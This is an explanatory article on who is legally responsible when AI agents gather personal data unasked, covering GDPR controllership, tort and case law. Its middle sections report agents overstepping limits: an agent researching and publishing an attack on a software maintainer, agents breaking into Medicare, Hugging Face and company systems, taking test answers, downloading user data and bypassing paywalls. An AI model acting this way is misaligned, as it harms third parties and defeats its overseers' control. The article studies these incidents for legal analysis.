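# Who is responsible when an AI agent gathers personal data without being told to

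## What does it mean for an AI agent to gather personal data nobody asked it to gather?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps with tools such as a web browser, a mail account or a database. The person who sets the goal rarely lists everything the agent may look up, and some of it will be personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. *Uninstructed collection* is an agent's gathering of personal data that no human specifically requested. Someone may be legally responsible for it under data protection law, tort law (the law of civil wrongs), or both. The main data protection laws here are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, the UK GDPR.

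In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its *Tech futures* report on agentic AI. One of the new risks it lists is that agents may process personal information "beyond what is necessary to achieve instructions or aims". The ICO presents the report as early thinking, not guidance. In February, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which covers agents in organisations but not domestic use.

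### How an agent turns a goal into steps

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes the core of an agent when developers connect it to other software, such as databases, a memory and ways of acting on the outside world. The ICO calls this arrangement scaffolding. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a simple example in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). Someone tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent splits the goal into smaller tasks (choose a place, search for accommodation, keep to a budget) and makes the bookings through a browser.

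Each of these tasks runs through the same loop. The model writes a plan and picks the next step. The surrounding software carries out that step by calling a tool, such as a web search or a database query. The model reads the result, and some or all of it goes into memory. The model then plans again using the new information, and the loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or something stops it.

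Personal data can enter at nearly every point in the loop. Planning brings in none by itself, but it determines what will come in later. According to the AEPD, an agent's autonomy extends to which internal or external sources it consults and what information it takes into account. A plan may also contain a subtask that the goal never required.

The tool call then opens the source, which may be any website the agent can reach or an organisation's own mailbox, meeting notes or customer database. These internal sources are full of details about people who have nothing to do with the task. The call can also disclose data, since a search for a named person gives that name to whoever runs the search service. The AEPD treats such calls as partial outputs, which can reveal personal data even though the user never sees them.

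Sources usually contain more information than the question requires. The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that needs to know whether one employee is on the guest list for an event. If an AI agent downloads the list, it answers the question but also collects the details of every other guest. The organisation could have asked the organiser about the one name instead. The AEPD points out that the problem would be the same if a human clerk had downloaded the list. In either case, the outcome depends on how the organisation designed the task and what instructions it gave.

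An agent may keep whatever it reads. A language model has no memory of its own, so the people who build and configure the agent decide what it stores. Short-term memory lasts for one run of a task, while long-term memory carries over to later sessions and may include a profile that the agent keeps updating. A customer service agent that uses old complaints to handle new ones will therefore draw on one customer's data while serving another. Activity logs also store prompts, results and inferences, and when an organisation uses one model for several tasks, the model's logs combine personal data from all of them.

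Some personal data appear in none of the sources an agent reads, because the model infers them. The ICO's list of risks includes the unintended inference of special category data, the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health, religion and ethnic origin. An agent that finds a gap in someone's career and a post thanking hospital staff might record an illness the person never mentioned.

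The agent also does not follow the same path each time. According to the AEPD, even a slight delay in a tool's response can change the whole plan, so two runs of the same instruction may collect different data. Errors also compound. An agent that mistakes an incomplete search result for a complete one may draw a false inference and then carry out the wrong tasks. This creates a legal difficulty, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), because organisations are supposed to assess privacy risks before they use a system, but they struggle to specify in advance which personal data an agent will process, or for what purposes.

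### Choosing the goal and choosing the solution

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of autonomy in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Only the human user has goal autonomy, the power to decide what the system is for, but the user grants the agent solution autonomy, the power to decide how to achieve that goal. Applied to information, solution autonomy amounts to *delegated discretion*, which includes the freedom to decide which information to seek.

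A person who sets a goal and leaves the means open has accepted that the agent will look at things nobody listed, so data gathering can be authorised even if nobody asked for it. It is hard to say how far that acceptance extends.

Employers have long faced a similar problem with staff, so the AEPD advises organisations to start their analysis with the human equivalent and then add whatever is specific to the agent. Its example is an agent that notices a business trip in an employee's diary and arranges it. An office assistant or an outside travel agency would consult the same diary and the same hotels.

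Reed and colleagues think the peculiarities are large. An agent imitates causal reasoning and may confuse correlation with cause. Its tolerance for a given risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to detect. Its explanation of why it took a step may be plausible but unrelated to what actually produced the step. The AEPD's comparison still largely works for deciding which duties apply, but these points weaken any assumption that an organisation can foresee what its agent will collect, or find out afterwards why it did so.

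### The recruitment example and the three grades

The ICO expects workplace uses of agents to include recruitment, where they could filter applicants and hold first interviews by chatbot. Suppose a recruitment firm has a candidate's CV, and a consultant at the firm asks its agent to verify the candidate's work history, meaning that she held the jobs she lists on the dates she gives. The consultant doesn't say which sources to use. Under the firm's standing instructions, the agent must stay out of the members-only pages of a professional association's website.

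In version one, the agent finds the candidate's public profile on a professional networking site and compares the dates with those on her CV. Nobody told it to open the profile, but reading it is a way of doing the job. This is *unspecified collection*, which means uninstructed collection that serves the purpose the user gave the agent.

In version two, the agent reads the same profile, then reads the candidate's social media posts and notes that she mentions an illness. The illness has no bearing on whether she held the jobs. It might help someone guess at future absences, but the consultant did not ask about those. This is *off-purpose collection*, which serves a purpose that nobody gave the agent.

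In version three, the agent enters one of the members-only pages the firm told it to avoid and copies details of the candidate's past posts. This is *prohibited collection*, which breaks an instruction or an access restriction. A page behind a login would count even if the firm had never mentioned it. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may break free of constraints that hinder its goal, and they cite a July 2026 newspaper report of an OpenAI agent hacking a rival platform.

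Collection is prohibited if it breaks a rule, even though it may serve the user's purpose very well. The association's page, for example, could hold exactly the dates the consultant wants. Whether collection is unspecified or off-purpose depends on how the user framed the purpose. If the consultant had asked for "a full picture of the candidate", the note about her illness would be harder to call off-purpose. The ICO lists as a risk that organisations will define purposes too broadly in order to accommodate open-ended agents.

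Off-purpose collection also makes it somewhat harder to defend the claim that only humans have goal autonomy. The AEPD accepts that bringing an agent into an existing activity can add new purposes to that activity. The facts of version two fit both an agent that merely chose a clumsy way to reach the consultant's goal and one that in effect pursued a different goal.

The three grades describe how far the agent strayed from what its user wanted, not whether the collection was legal. A firm can break data protection law even through collection that served its purpose exactly.

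### The parties

| Party | Meaning | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The person whom the data are about | The candidate, and anyone else whose details the agent picks up |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts an agent to work for its own ends | The recruitment firm |
| Supplier | The company that offers the finished agent as a product or service | The software company that provides the firm's agent |
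| Developer | The company that trains the underlying model | The AI company whose model the supplier uses |
| Website operator | Whoever runs a site that the agent reads | The networking site, the social network and the professional association |
| Private user | An individual who runs an agent outside any business or profession | Nobody; an example would be someone whose own agent looks into a prospective flatmate |

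One company may be both supplier and developer. The labels also vary between authors. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for roughly the role labelled "supplier" in the table, and "user" for the organisation labelled "deployer" in both the table and the EU's AI Act.

The AEPD traces an agent's behaviour to the team that designs it, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets its objectives and decides which tools it can use. Reed and colleagues add that none of them sees the whole system. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but has little idea that a recruitment firm will use it to find employment records, and the firm, which knows the task, may know nothing about those failures. The Law Commission notes that separate companies, sometimes in different countries, can also be involved in preparing data or adapting the model.

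### Duties that follow a role, and liability for a wrong

Data protection law applies to the *processing* of personal data, which covers almost any operation on them, including collection, storage and deletion. It assigns responsibilities by role. A *controller* determines the purposes and means of the processing, alone or with others. Parties that determine these together are *joint controllers*. A *processor* processes personal data on a controller's behalf. In the AEPD's travel example, the organisation is the controller. An outside agency that books its trips is a processor, as is a company that provides the whole agent as a service. These definitions are harder to apply when no human chose the data.

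Most duties fall on the controller. It needs a lawful basis for the processing, must collect no more than the purpose requires, must tell people what it does with their data, and must be able to demonstrate that it complies. A supervisory authority, the public regulator that enforces these rules, can investigate and impose a fine even if nobody has suffered harm. A data subject who has suffered damage can claim compensation. Reed and colleagues call the regime outcome-based because, in theory, the reason for a failure is irrelevant, but they find that regulators soften this considerably in practice.

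A claimant in tort has to show that the defendant committed a wrong or is liable for someone else's. The usual example of a defendant's own wrong is negligence, which means that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused foreseeable harm as a result. Liability for someone else's wrong is mainly vicarious liability, which typically makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer is not at fault. After version two, a regulator could ask the recruitment firm what lawful ground it had for recording the candidate's illness, while a court hearing a negligence claim would ask who had been careless and what harm resulted.

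The agent itself cannot be the defendant in either kind of case. The Law Commission explains that AI systems have no separate legal personality at present, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, and a claimant has to find a human being or an organisation to hold accountable. Sometimes there may be none, which the Commission calls a liability gap, though it cautions that such gaps may not materialise. The word "agent" can mislead here, because software is not an agent in the older legal sense of a person with authority to act on someone else's behalf.

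In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on non-deliberate harms drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It does not cover data protection. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement takes the position that nobody can be vicariously liable in tort for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person, though an employer can still be liable for a human employee who acts wrongfully while using one. The recruitment firm could therefore be vicariously liable for a wrong by its consultant, but not for a wrong by the agent.

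The point is easier to settle in data protection law, because the controller bears the duties whatever tools it uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports the AEPD's position that technological autonomy does not displace legal responsibility, and the Dutch authority warned in the same month that organisations remain fully accountable for the agents they deploy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that the law treats the agent as the controller's instrument, but objects that this identifies who is liable for the processing without showing whether the agent's action was authorised, proportionate or reversible. In version three, for example, the agent did something the firm had expressly forbidden.

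## What have agents done so far, and how often do they take more data than a task needs?

The fullest public account of an agent researching a person unasked comes from the person it researched, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the events over four blog posts.

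### The MJ Rathbun case

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. It had proposed a change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh says he turned it down because the project requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and because he had written up the task for beginners to learn from. After the rejection, the agent went through his past contributions, searched the web for information about him and wrote a 1,100-word post attacking his character, with some false details. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

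Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's schedule from public activity records on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's volunteers share code. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. Hardly any human could have kept to that schedule, so the records are good evidence that software did the work. They are weaker evidence about who chose the target, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any point.

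The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. Its main job was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to schedule its own work, watch for mentions of itself, respond to comments and blog often, which spared the operator from dealing with its messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

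The operator describes sending "five to ten word replies with min supervision" and denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the operator most likely left out a "not". The operator told the agent to act more professionally only after people had complained.

The operator had been more careful with their own data. The agent had separate accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, which kept the operator's personal information out of its reach. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything the agent was doing.

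An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a configuration file called SOUL.md. MJ Rathbun's file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" and "Be resourceful", which meant searching for an answer before asking anyone. One passage touched on personal data: "Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The first sentence restricts what the agent discloses but not what it looks up, and the second comes close to a general permission. Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no order to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

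It is also unclear who wrote the agent's file. OpenClaw's default version includes a line about being resourceful before asking and an invitation for the agent to revise the file as it goes. The operator does not know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared, and either the operator or the agent may have added them.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, whether the operator wrote its combative file or the file became combative through the agent's own edits. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. The speed of the research, the style of the posts and the apology all suggest autonomy. But the operator is anonymous, could have invented the file, and has an interest in playing down their own part. Shambaugh was the target of the attack and these are only his estimates,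 but he sets out the evidence for each possibility.

If the operator's account is true, most of this was off-purpose collection, because the agent's purpose was to fix scientific software and Shambaugh's character had nothing to do with whether the code worked. The operator had also told the agent to respond to comments, so reading Shambaugh's reasons for the rejection served that purpose and would be unspecified collection. If the operator ordered the attack, any research the order didn't spell out would also be unspecified collection. If a human did the research, no agent collected anything.

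The collection doesn't look prohibited, since the agent appears to have read only public pages and no known instruction forbade it to research people. The file contained the rule "Don't be an asshole", but that applies more to the publication than to the reading. Whether someone who runs an agent privately has a data controller's duties is a separate question.

A later comment from the agent's account disputed that the operator was responsible, on the grounds that a boss who corrects an employee only after the event "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand". A court considering negligence would be more likely to take the opposite view, because failure to supervise is a common basis for finding fault. Shambaugh calls the comment confused and advises against relying on it, but it matches the operator's account on one point, that the guidance came after the attack.

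Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. By then the post had turned some readers against Shambaugh. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

### The Medicare statistics service

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

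OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare service and retrieved public and non-public data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The time difference with the United States would explain the discrepancy.

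OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told Services Australia 29 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent. The incident was public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement.

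OpenAI's email said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also said that the company's review had "found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". The agent took non-public information that nobody had asked it to take, but nothing published so far shows that the information was about identifiable people, which any claim under Australian privacy law would have to establish. The Medicare incident is therefore not an established example of an agent collecting personal data without being told to.

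The statement is limited evidence because the company was reviewing its own agent's conduct, and finding no evidence of access doesn't prove that no access took place. However, a statistics service is less likely to hold patient records than a claims system.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI was constructive once it had made contact, but that the timing and method of its first disclosure were inadequate. The review recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. If the files had contained personal data, the people concerned would have had no way of knowing for almost three months.

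### Incidents that the laboratories reported

Several other incidents in 2026 involved models that a developer was testing for hacking ability. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during one such test. The models were looking for the answers to the test and took them from Hugging Face's production database. They also got into four accounts on four other services, two of which they only read.

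OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved and tightened the controls on its research systems. It also began notifying the owners of the other services, and arranged for two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Test answers are not personal data, but the accounts may have contained some. OpenAI does not describe the accounts' contents.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude had reached the real systems of three organisations in six of the runs. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into one company's database and had access to several hundred rows of live production data.

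In September, Anthropic added that this model had "downloaded user data in bulk" and deleted records. This is the clearest sign in any of the laboratories' reports that an incident involved personal data, because user data normally relates to identifiable people. The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

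Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs, notified the organisations and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the access themselves. As in the Medicare case, the people affected could learn of it only if the developer searched its own records and told someone.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it mainly blamed the test setup, because the prompts told Claude it had no internet access when it did. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased against evidence that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers re-ran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The original prompts had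 not stated which systems were in scope, which left the agent very wide discretion. A clearer limit would probably have helped, at least for this model.

These tests are a poor guide to ordinary work, because in each one the model was told to break into something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is a better guide. It includes cases in which Claude reached data that websites had placed behind an access token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effect. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

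In one of these cases, Claude obtained vote counts from the state of Georgia that are normally for sale. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that the counts were aggregates and that Claude did not reach any voter registration records.

The table sorts the cases by the three grades. "Near case" means the agent took something without permission, but nobody has shown that it was personal data.

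| Case | Evidence of personal data | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Yes, information about Shambaugh | Mostly off-purpose, if the operator's account is true |
| Medicare statistics service | None found | Near case; otherwise prohibited |
| Hugging Face and four accounts elsewhere | None in the test answers; unclear for the accounts | Near case; otherwise prohibited |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, user data in bulk | Prohibited |
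| The other three Claude hacking-test incidents | Unclear | Near cases; otherwise prohibited |
| Georgia vote counts | None | Near case; otherwise prohibited |

None of the incidents in the table mainly involves unspecified collection, although this is probably the most common grade in practice. When a recruitment agent opens a candidate's public profile to check a date, nothing breaks and nobody reports it. Publicly reported incidents therefore overrepresent agents that broke into something or upset someone.

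### How often agents take too much

The incident reports give some rates, but they vary enormously with the setup. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In its July review, Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%). The two figures count different events in different tests, and neither measures how often a model gathered personal data or how often it gathered more than it needed.

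Anthropic also built a simulated challenge that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. These results are some evidence about the risk of prohibited collection, since they show how readily a model crosses a stated boundary that blocks its task. The evidence is limited because most office tasks, unlike this challenge, have a legitimate solution.

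AgentDAM, a benchmark that a team at Meta released in 2025, tests whether agents practise data minimisation, which the team defines as using potentially sensitive information only when the task requires it. The benchmark has 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and an online shop. Each task comes with material, such as an email thread, that mixes details the agent needs with sensitive details it doesn't need. If the task were to ask a shop for a refund, the thread might also mention the customer's divorce.

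The agent carries out the task on the site, and a language model then checks whether its actions revealed any of the unneeded details. The team tested agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models and found them prone to using sensitive information unnecessarily. Adding privacy instructions with worked examples reduced the problem.

Later experiments produced similar findings. *Privacy in Action* (Wang et al., 2025) tested agents on tasks such as writing a message with access to private records. Agents disclosed something they should have withheld in about 33% of cases when built on GPT-4o and about 36% when built on DeepSeek-R1. Adding a step that checked whether each piece of information was appropriate to share in context cut those rates to about 8% and 7%. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark, had several agents negotiate or collaborate while each held private information. GPT-5 leaked up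 to 35% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 51%, even with explicit instructions not to reveal it. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages may not describe current agents.

These three experiments measure leakage, which is how much of the personal data supplied by the researchers the agent passes on. They don't measure excessive collection. In the AEPD's guest-list example, an agent that collected every guest's details but reported only the name it was checking would get a perfect score on a leakage test. An agent that mentions a customer's divorce in a refund request has leaked information the user gave it, even though it collected nothing itself. A leakage rate of 33% therefore doesn't show how often agents collect too much, which could be in more or less than a third of their tasks.

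To measure excessive collection, researchers would need to identify the smallest set of records sufficient for each task and compare it with a log of everything the agent opened and stored. Excessive storage is fairly simple to judge, because an agent that has answered its question seldom needs to keep the other records it found. Excessive reading is harder to judge, because an agent, like a human clerk, often cannot tell which document contains the answer until it has opened several. Researchers would have to decide how much searching is reasonable for each task, and a regulator would have to make much the same judgement when deciding whether a controller had collected more than its purpose required.

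## Who is the controller when no human chose the data?

A regulator has to identify the controller before it can ask whether the controller collected too much data. Under the GDPR, the controller's identity depends on who made certain decisions about the processing. When an AI agent collects data without being told to, it makes some of those decisions itself, but it cannot be a controller. Unless the law attributes the agent's choices to a person or an organisation, nobody has a controller's duties towards the people whose data it collected.

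### The definition in Article 4(7)

Article 4(7) of the GDPR defines a controller as the "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, alone or jointly with others. The UK GDPR uses the same test. The fullest official commentary is *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national supervisory authorities. The EDPB's guidelines don't bind the courts, but the national authorities generally follow them.

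Almost any person or organisation can be a controller, but an AI agent can't, because it is neither a person nor a body ("agency" in the definition of a controller means a government agency). Within a company, the controller is normally the company itself, not the employee or department that handles the data.

To *determine* something means to have decisive influence over it in practice. A contract that names one company as the controller has no effect if another company makes the decisions. The EDPB suggests asking why the processing is happening and who decided that it should happen for that purpose. A regulator has to ask these questions about each processing operation separately. The recruitment firm is clearly the controller when it checks a candidate's work history, but that doesn't settle whether it is also the controller when its agent records her illness.

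A controller must make decisions about both why personal data is processed (the *purpose*) and how (the *means*). The EDPB uses a dictionary definition of "purpose", "an anticipated outcome that is intended or that guides your planned actions". It also wants regulators to interpret the definition of "controller" broadly, to avoid gaps in the protection of data subjects and make the rules hard to evade.

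### Essential and non-essential means

A controller doesn't have to decide every detail. According to the EDPB, only the controller may decide the *essential means* of processing: which data to process, whose data, for how long, and who may access them. These choices are closely tied to whether the processing is lawful and proportionate. The controller may leave *non-essential means* to a processor. These are practical matters, such as the type of software or the detailed security measures.

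In one of the EDPB's examples, an employer hires a payroll company. The employer says whom to pay, how much, and how long to keep the records. The payroll company picks its own software but is still a processor. The bank that makes the payments decides which data it needs and how long to store them, so it is a controller.

An agent given discretion may decide matters that the EDPB reserves for the controller. The table shows who decides what when the consultant asks the agent to verify a candidate's work history but names no sources.

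| Decision | Kind | Who makes it in the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Why process the data | Purpose | The consultant, for the firm |
| Which data | Essential means | Largely the agent |
| Whose data | Essential means | The consultant for the candidate; the agent for anyone else it reads about |
| How long to keep them | Essential means | Whoever configured the agent's memory, or the agent if it chooses what to save |
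| Who receives them | Essential means | Partly the agent, for example when it enters the candidate's name in a search service |
| Which software and security measures | Non-essential means | The firm or its supplier |

An outside business that made the same decisions as the agent could become a controller, but software cannot. The EDPB gives the example of an accounting firm that audits a client without detailed instructions. The firm is a controller in its own right because it decides which data it needs, which people to include and how long to keep the records.

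However, the EDPB distinguishes essential from non-essential means in order to divide responsibility between separate organisations. It doesn't apply the distinction within a single organisation. In another of its examples, a company's marketing department decides with considerable independence which customers to target and what data to use. The company is still the controller, because the campaign belongs to its business and serves its purposes. Organisations have always let their staff decide essential means. The narrower question with an agent is whether an organisation is also responsible for those decisions when software makes them.

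### What the EU Court of Justice has held

In three cases before the EU's highest court, organisations argued that they weren't controllers because they hadn't chosen the data or had never seen it. The Court decided all three under the directive that preceded the GDPR, but according to the EDPB the concept of a controller has not changed since. The judgments also remain part of British case law because the Court issued them before the Brexit transition period ended, though the higher British courts may depart from them.

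In *Google Spain* (C-131/12, 2014), Mario Costeja González complained to the AEPD that Google searches for his name led to two 1998 newspaper notices about a property auction connected with his social security debts. Google argued that a search engine processes everything on the web without separating personal data from the rest, and that it neither knew about these data nor controlled them. Advocate General Jääskinen, who advised the Court, largely agreed. He thought a controller had to be aware of some defined category of personal data and intend to process them as personal data.

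The Court rejected that view. By running a crawler that explores the web automatically and constantly, a search engine operator collects, records and organises whatever personal data the pages contain. Google was the controller because it had decided why and how this would happen, even if nobody there knew that the notices about Costeja existed. But the Court required an operator to comply only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities.

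After *Google Spain*, a deployer can't avoid being the controller merely because no human chose the page its agent read. The judgment is less helpful in deciding whether the deployer set the purpose of the collection. Google built its crawler to index everything, so the crawler was doing what Google wanted when it collected the notices in that case. But a recruitment firm that asks an agent to check a candidate's employment dates doesn't want a record of the candidate's health.

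*Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018) concerned a German education company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors, but no access to the underlying personal data. The Court still found the company jointly responsible with Facebook, because opening the page had let Facebook collect the data, and the company could set criteria for the statistics, such as visitors' age or location. A deployer that never sees what its agent collects can therefore still be a controller. The Court added that merely using a social network doesn't make someone a controller, because a controller must have some influence over the processing.

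*Jehovan todistajat* (C-25/17, 2018) is the closest of the three to an agent with delegated discretion. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on the people they visited, including their names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances, to help them on later visits. Individual members decided when to take notes and what to write down, which is a choice of essential means in the EDPB's terms. The religious community said that only the members had access to the notes.

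The Court held that the community was a controller jointly with those members because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, it knew in general that members took notes, and the notes helped to spread its faith. The community did not need access to the notes, or to have given written instructions about them, to be a controller.

This strongly supports holding a deployer responsible when it sets an agent to work and leaves the choice of data open. The comparison has two weaknesses. The Finnish preachers could share the role of controller with their community because they were people, but an agent can't share it with its deployer. The preachers' notes also served the community's purpose, whereas an agent may collect data that doesn't serve its deployer's purpose.

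### How the regulators attribute an agent's choices

The AEPD classes AI agents as means of processing, like any other system an organisation might choose. The organisation also decides how much autonomy the agent has. It may limit the agent to proposing steps for a human to carry out, or let it work jointly with a human, act subject to consultation or approval, or act while a human watches. On this approach, an agent chooses the data only because an organisation decided to let it.

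The AEPD likewise attributes an agent's erratic behaviour to poor control over the particular system, not to the technology itself, though it admits that more complex systems are harder to control. If an agent adds new purposes or widens the range of data and data subjects, the controller must find a legal basis for the additional processing. The controller must also tell the people concerned before reusing existing data for a new purpose.

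An organisation can do this only for purposes it foresees. The AEPD clearly expects the controller to answer for the extra processing, but it doesn't explain who determined a purpose that first appeared while the agent was running.

The ICO reaches much the same position by a different argument. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report, states that AI agency doesn't remove human, "and therefore organisational, responsibility for data processing". The ICO concedes that developers and deployers lack full control over what an agent does, but argues that they still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate.

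The ICO warns that future agents may seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge, or reuse information collected for another purpose. It says that the obligations of data controllers stay the same, but it is less definite about who the controllers are. It says that identifying at least one is essential, and it lists the division of controller and processor responsibilities along the supply chain among the new risks of agentic AI. The ICO's report is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out. It is good evidence of how the British regulator is likely to approach a case, but it has less authority than a decision or a statutory code.

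### Choosing the agent as a choice of purposes and means

Reed and colleagues offer a legal argument for the result the regulators assume. A controller decides the purposes and means of processing. If a controller chooses a system that can decide these on its own, they argue, the system's later choices can't be separated from the decision to use it. Choosing the agent is therefore a decision about purposes and means, so the controller has no basis for denying liability for what the agent does.

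The EDPB's guidelines partly support this argument. In one example, a company stores customer data with a large cloud provider that offers a standard service the company can barely change. The company is still a controller because it decided to use that provider to process data for its own purposes. Adopting a tool that one can't shape may therefore count as determining the means. However, the guidelines treat the choice of software as a decision about non-essential means, which a processor could make. Reed and colleagues' argument therefore works only if choosing an agent is more than choosing software. It probably is, because an organisation that gives an agent free use of a browser has also decided to let the agent choose which data to collect. An organisation that picks a spreadsheet still makes that choice itself.

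A more serious objection is that the argument assumes the deployer is "the controller". The deployer is the controller for the employment check, but the dispute is about whether it is also the controller for what the agent did beyond that check.

The argument also seems to give the wrong result when applied to employers. An employer chooses its employees and gives them discretion, yet under the EDPB's guidelines an employee who uses personal data for private purposes becomes a separate controller. Choosing someone therefore doesn't make the employer the controller for everything that person later does. Reed and colleagues could reply that in such cases another person has taken over the role of controller, which software can't do. This is a good reply, but it relies on there being no one else to hold responsible, not on the deployer having decided the purpose.

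As evidence of regulators' practice, Reed and colleagues cite Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in March 2023 and the action that the French, British, Italian and Greek authorities took against Clearview AI, which scraped more than three billion images of faces from the web. The regulators did not treat the software as the responsible party in either case. But both companies ran their systems for their own purposes. Clearview wanted the faces, much as Google wanted its index, so the case is little help in deciding who is responsible when a system departs from its operator's purpose.

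### The Dutch tax authority's reported defence

Reed and colleagues' most direct example is the Dutch tax authority, which used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to them, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood AI model. They say the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, reasoning that an organisation takes on responsibility when it deploys a decision-making system and uses its output.

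The source cited for this exchange is weak. Judging by its title, the Dutch regulator's document is advice on a bill about the compensation scheme for wronged benefit claimants, which is an unlikely place for a ruling on a defence.

In December 2021 the regulator announced a fine of €2.75 million over the benefits affair, for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data. The tax authority had kept records of dual nationality that it should have deleted, had used nationality to look for organised fraud, and had used it as an indicator in a system that automatically marked some applications as high-risk. These findings all concern how the tax authority itself held and used the data, so the regulator did not have to reject a claim that a model had acted on its own to reach them.

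The fine is therefore solid evidence that an organisation is responsible for the automated systems it uses, but there is no confirmation that the tax authority raised the autonomy defence. Even if it did, the dispute was about scoring people with data the authority already held, not about a system that gathered more on its own.

### Unspecified and prohibited collection

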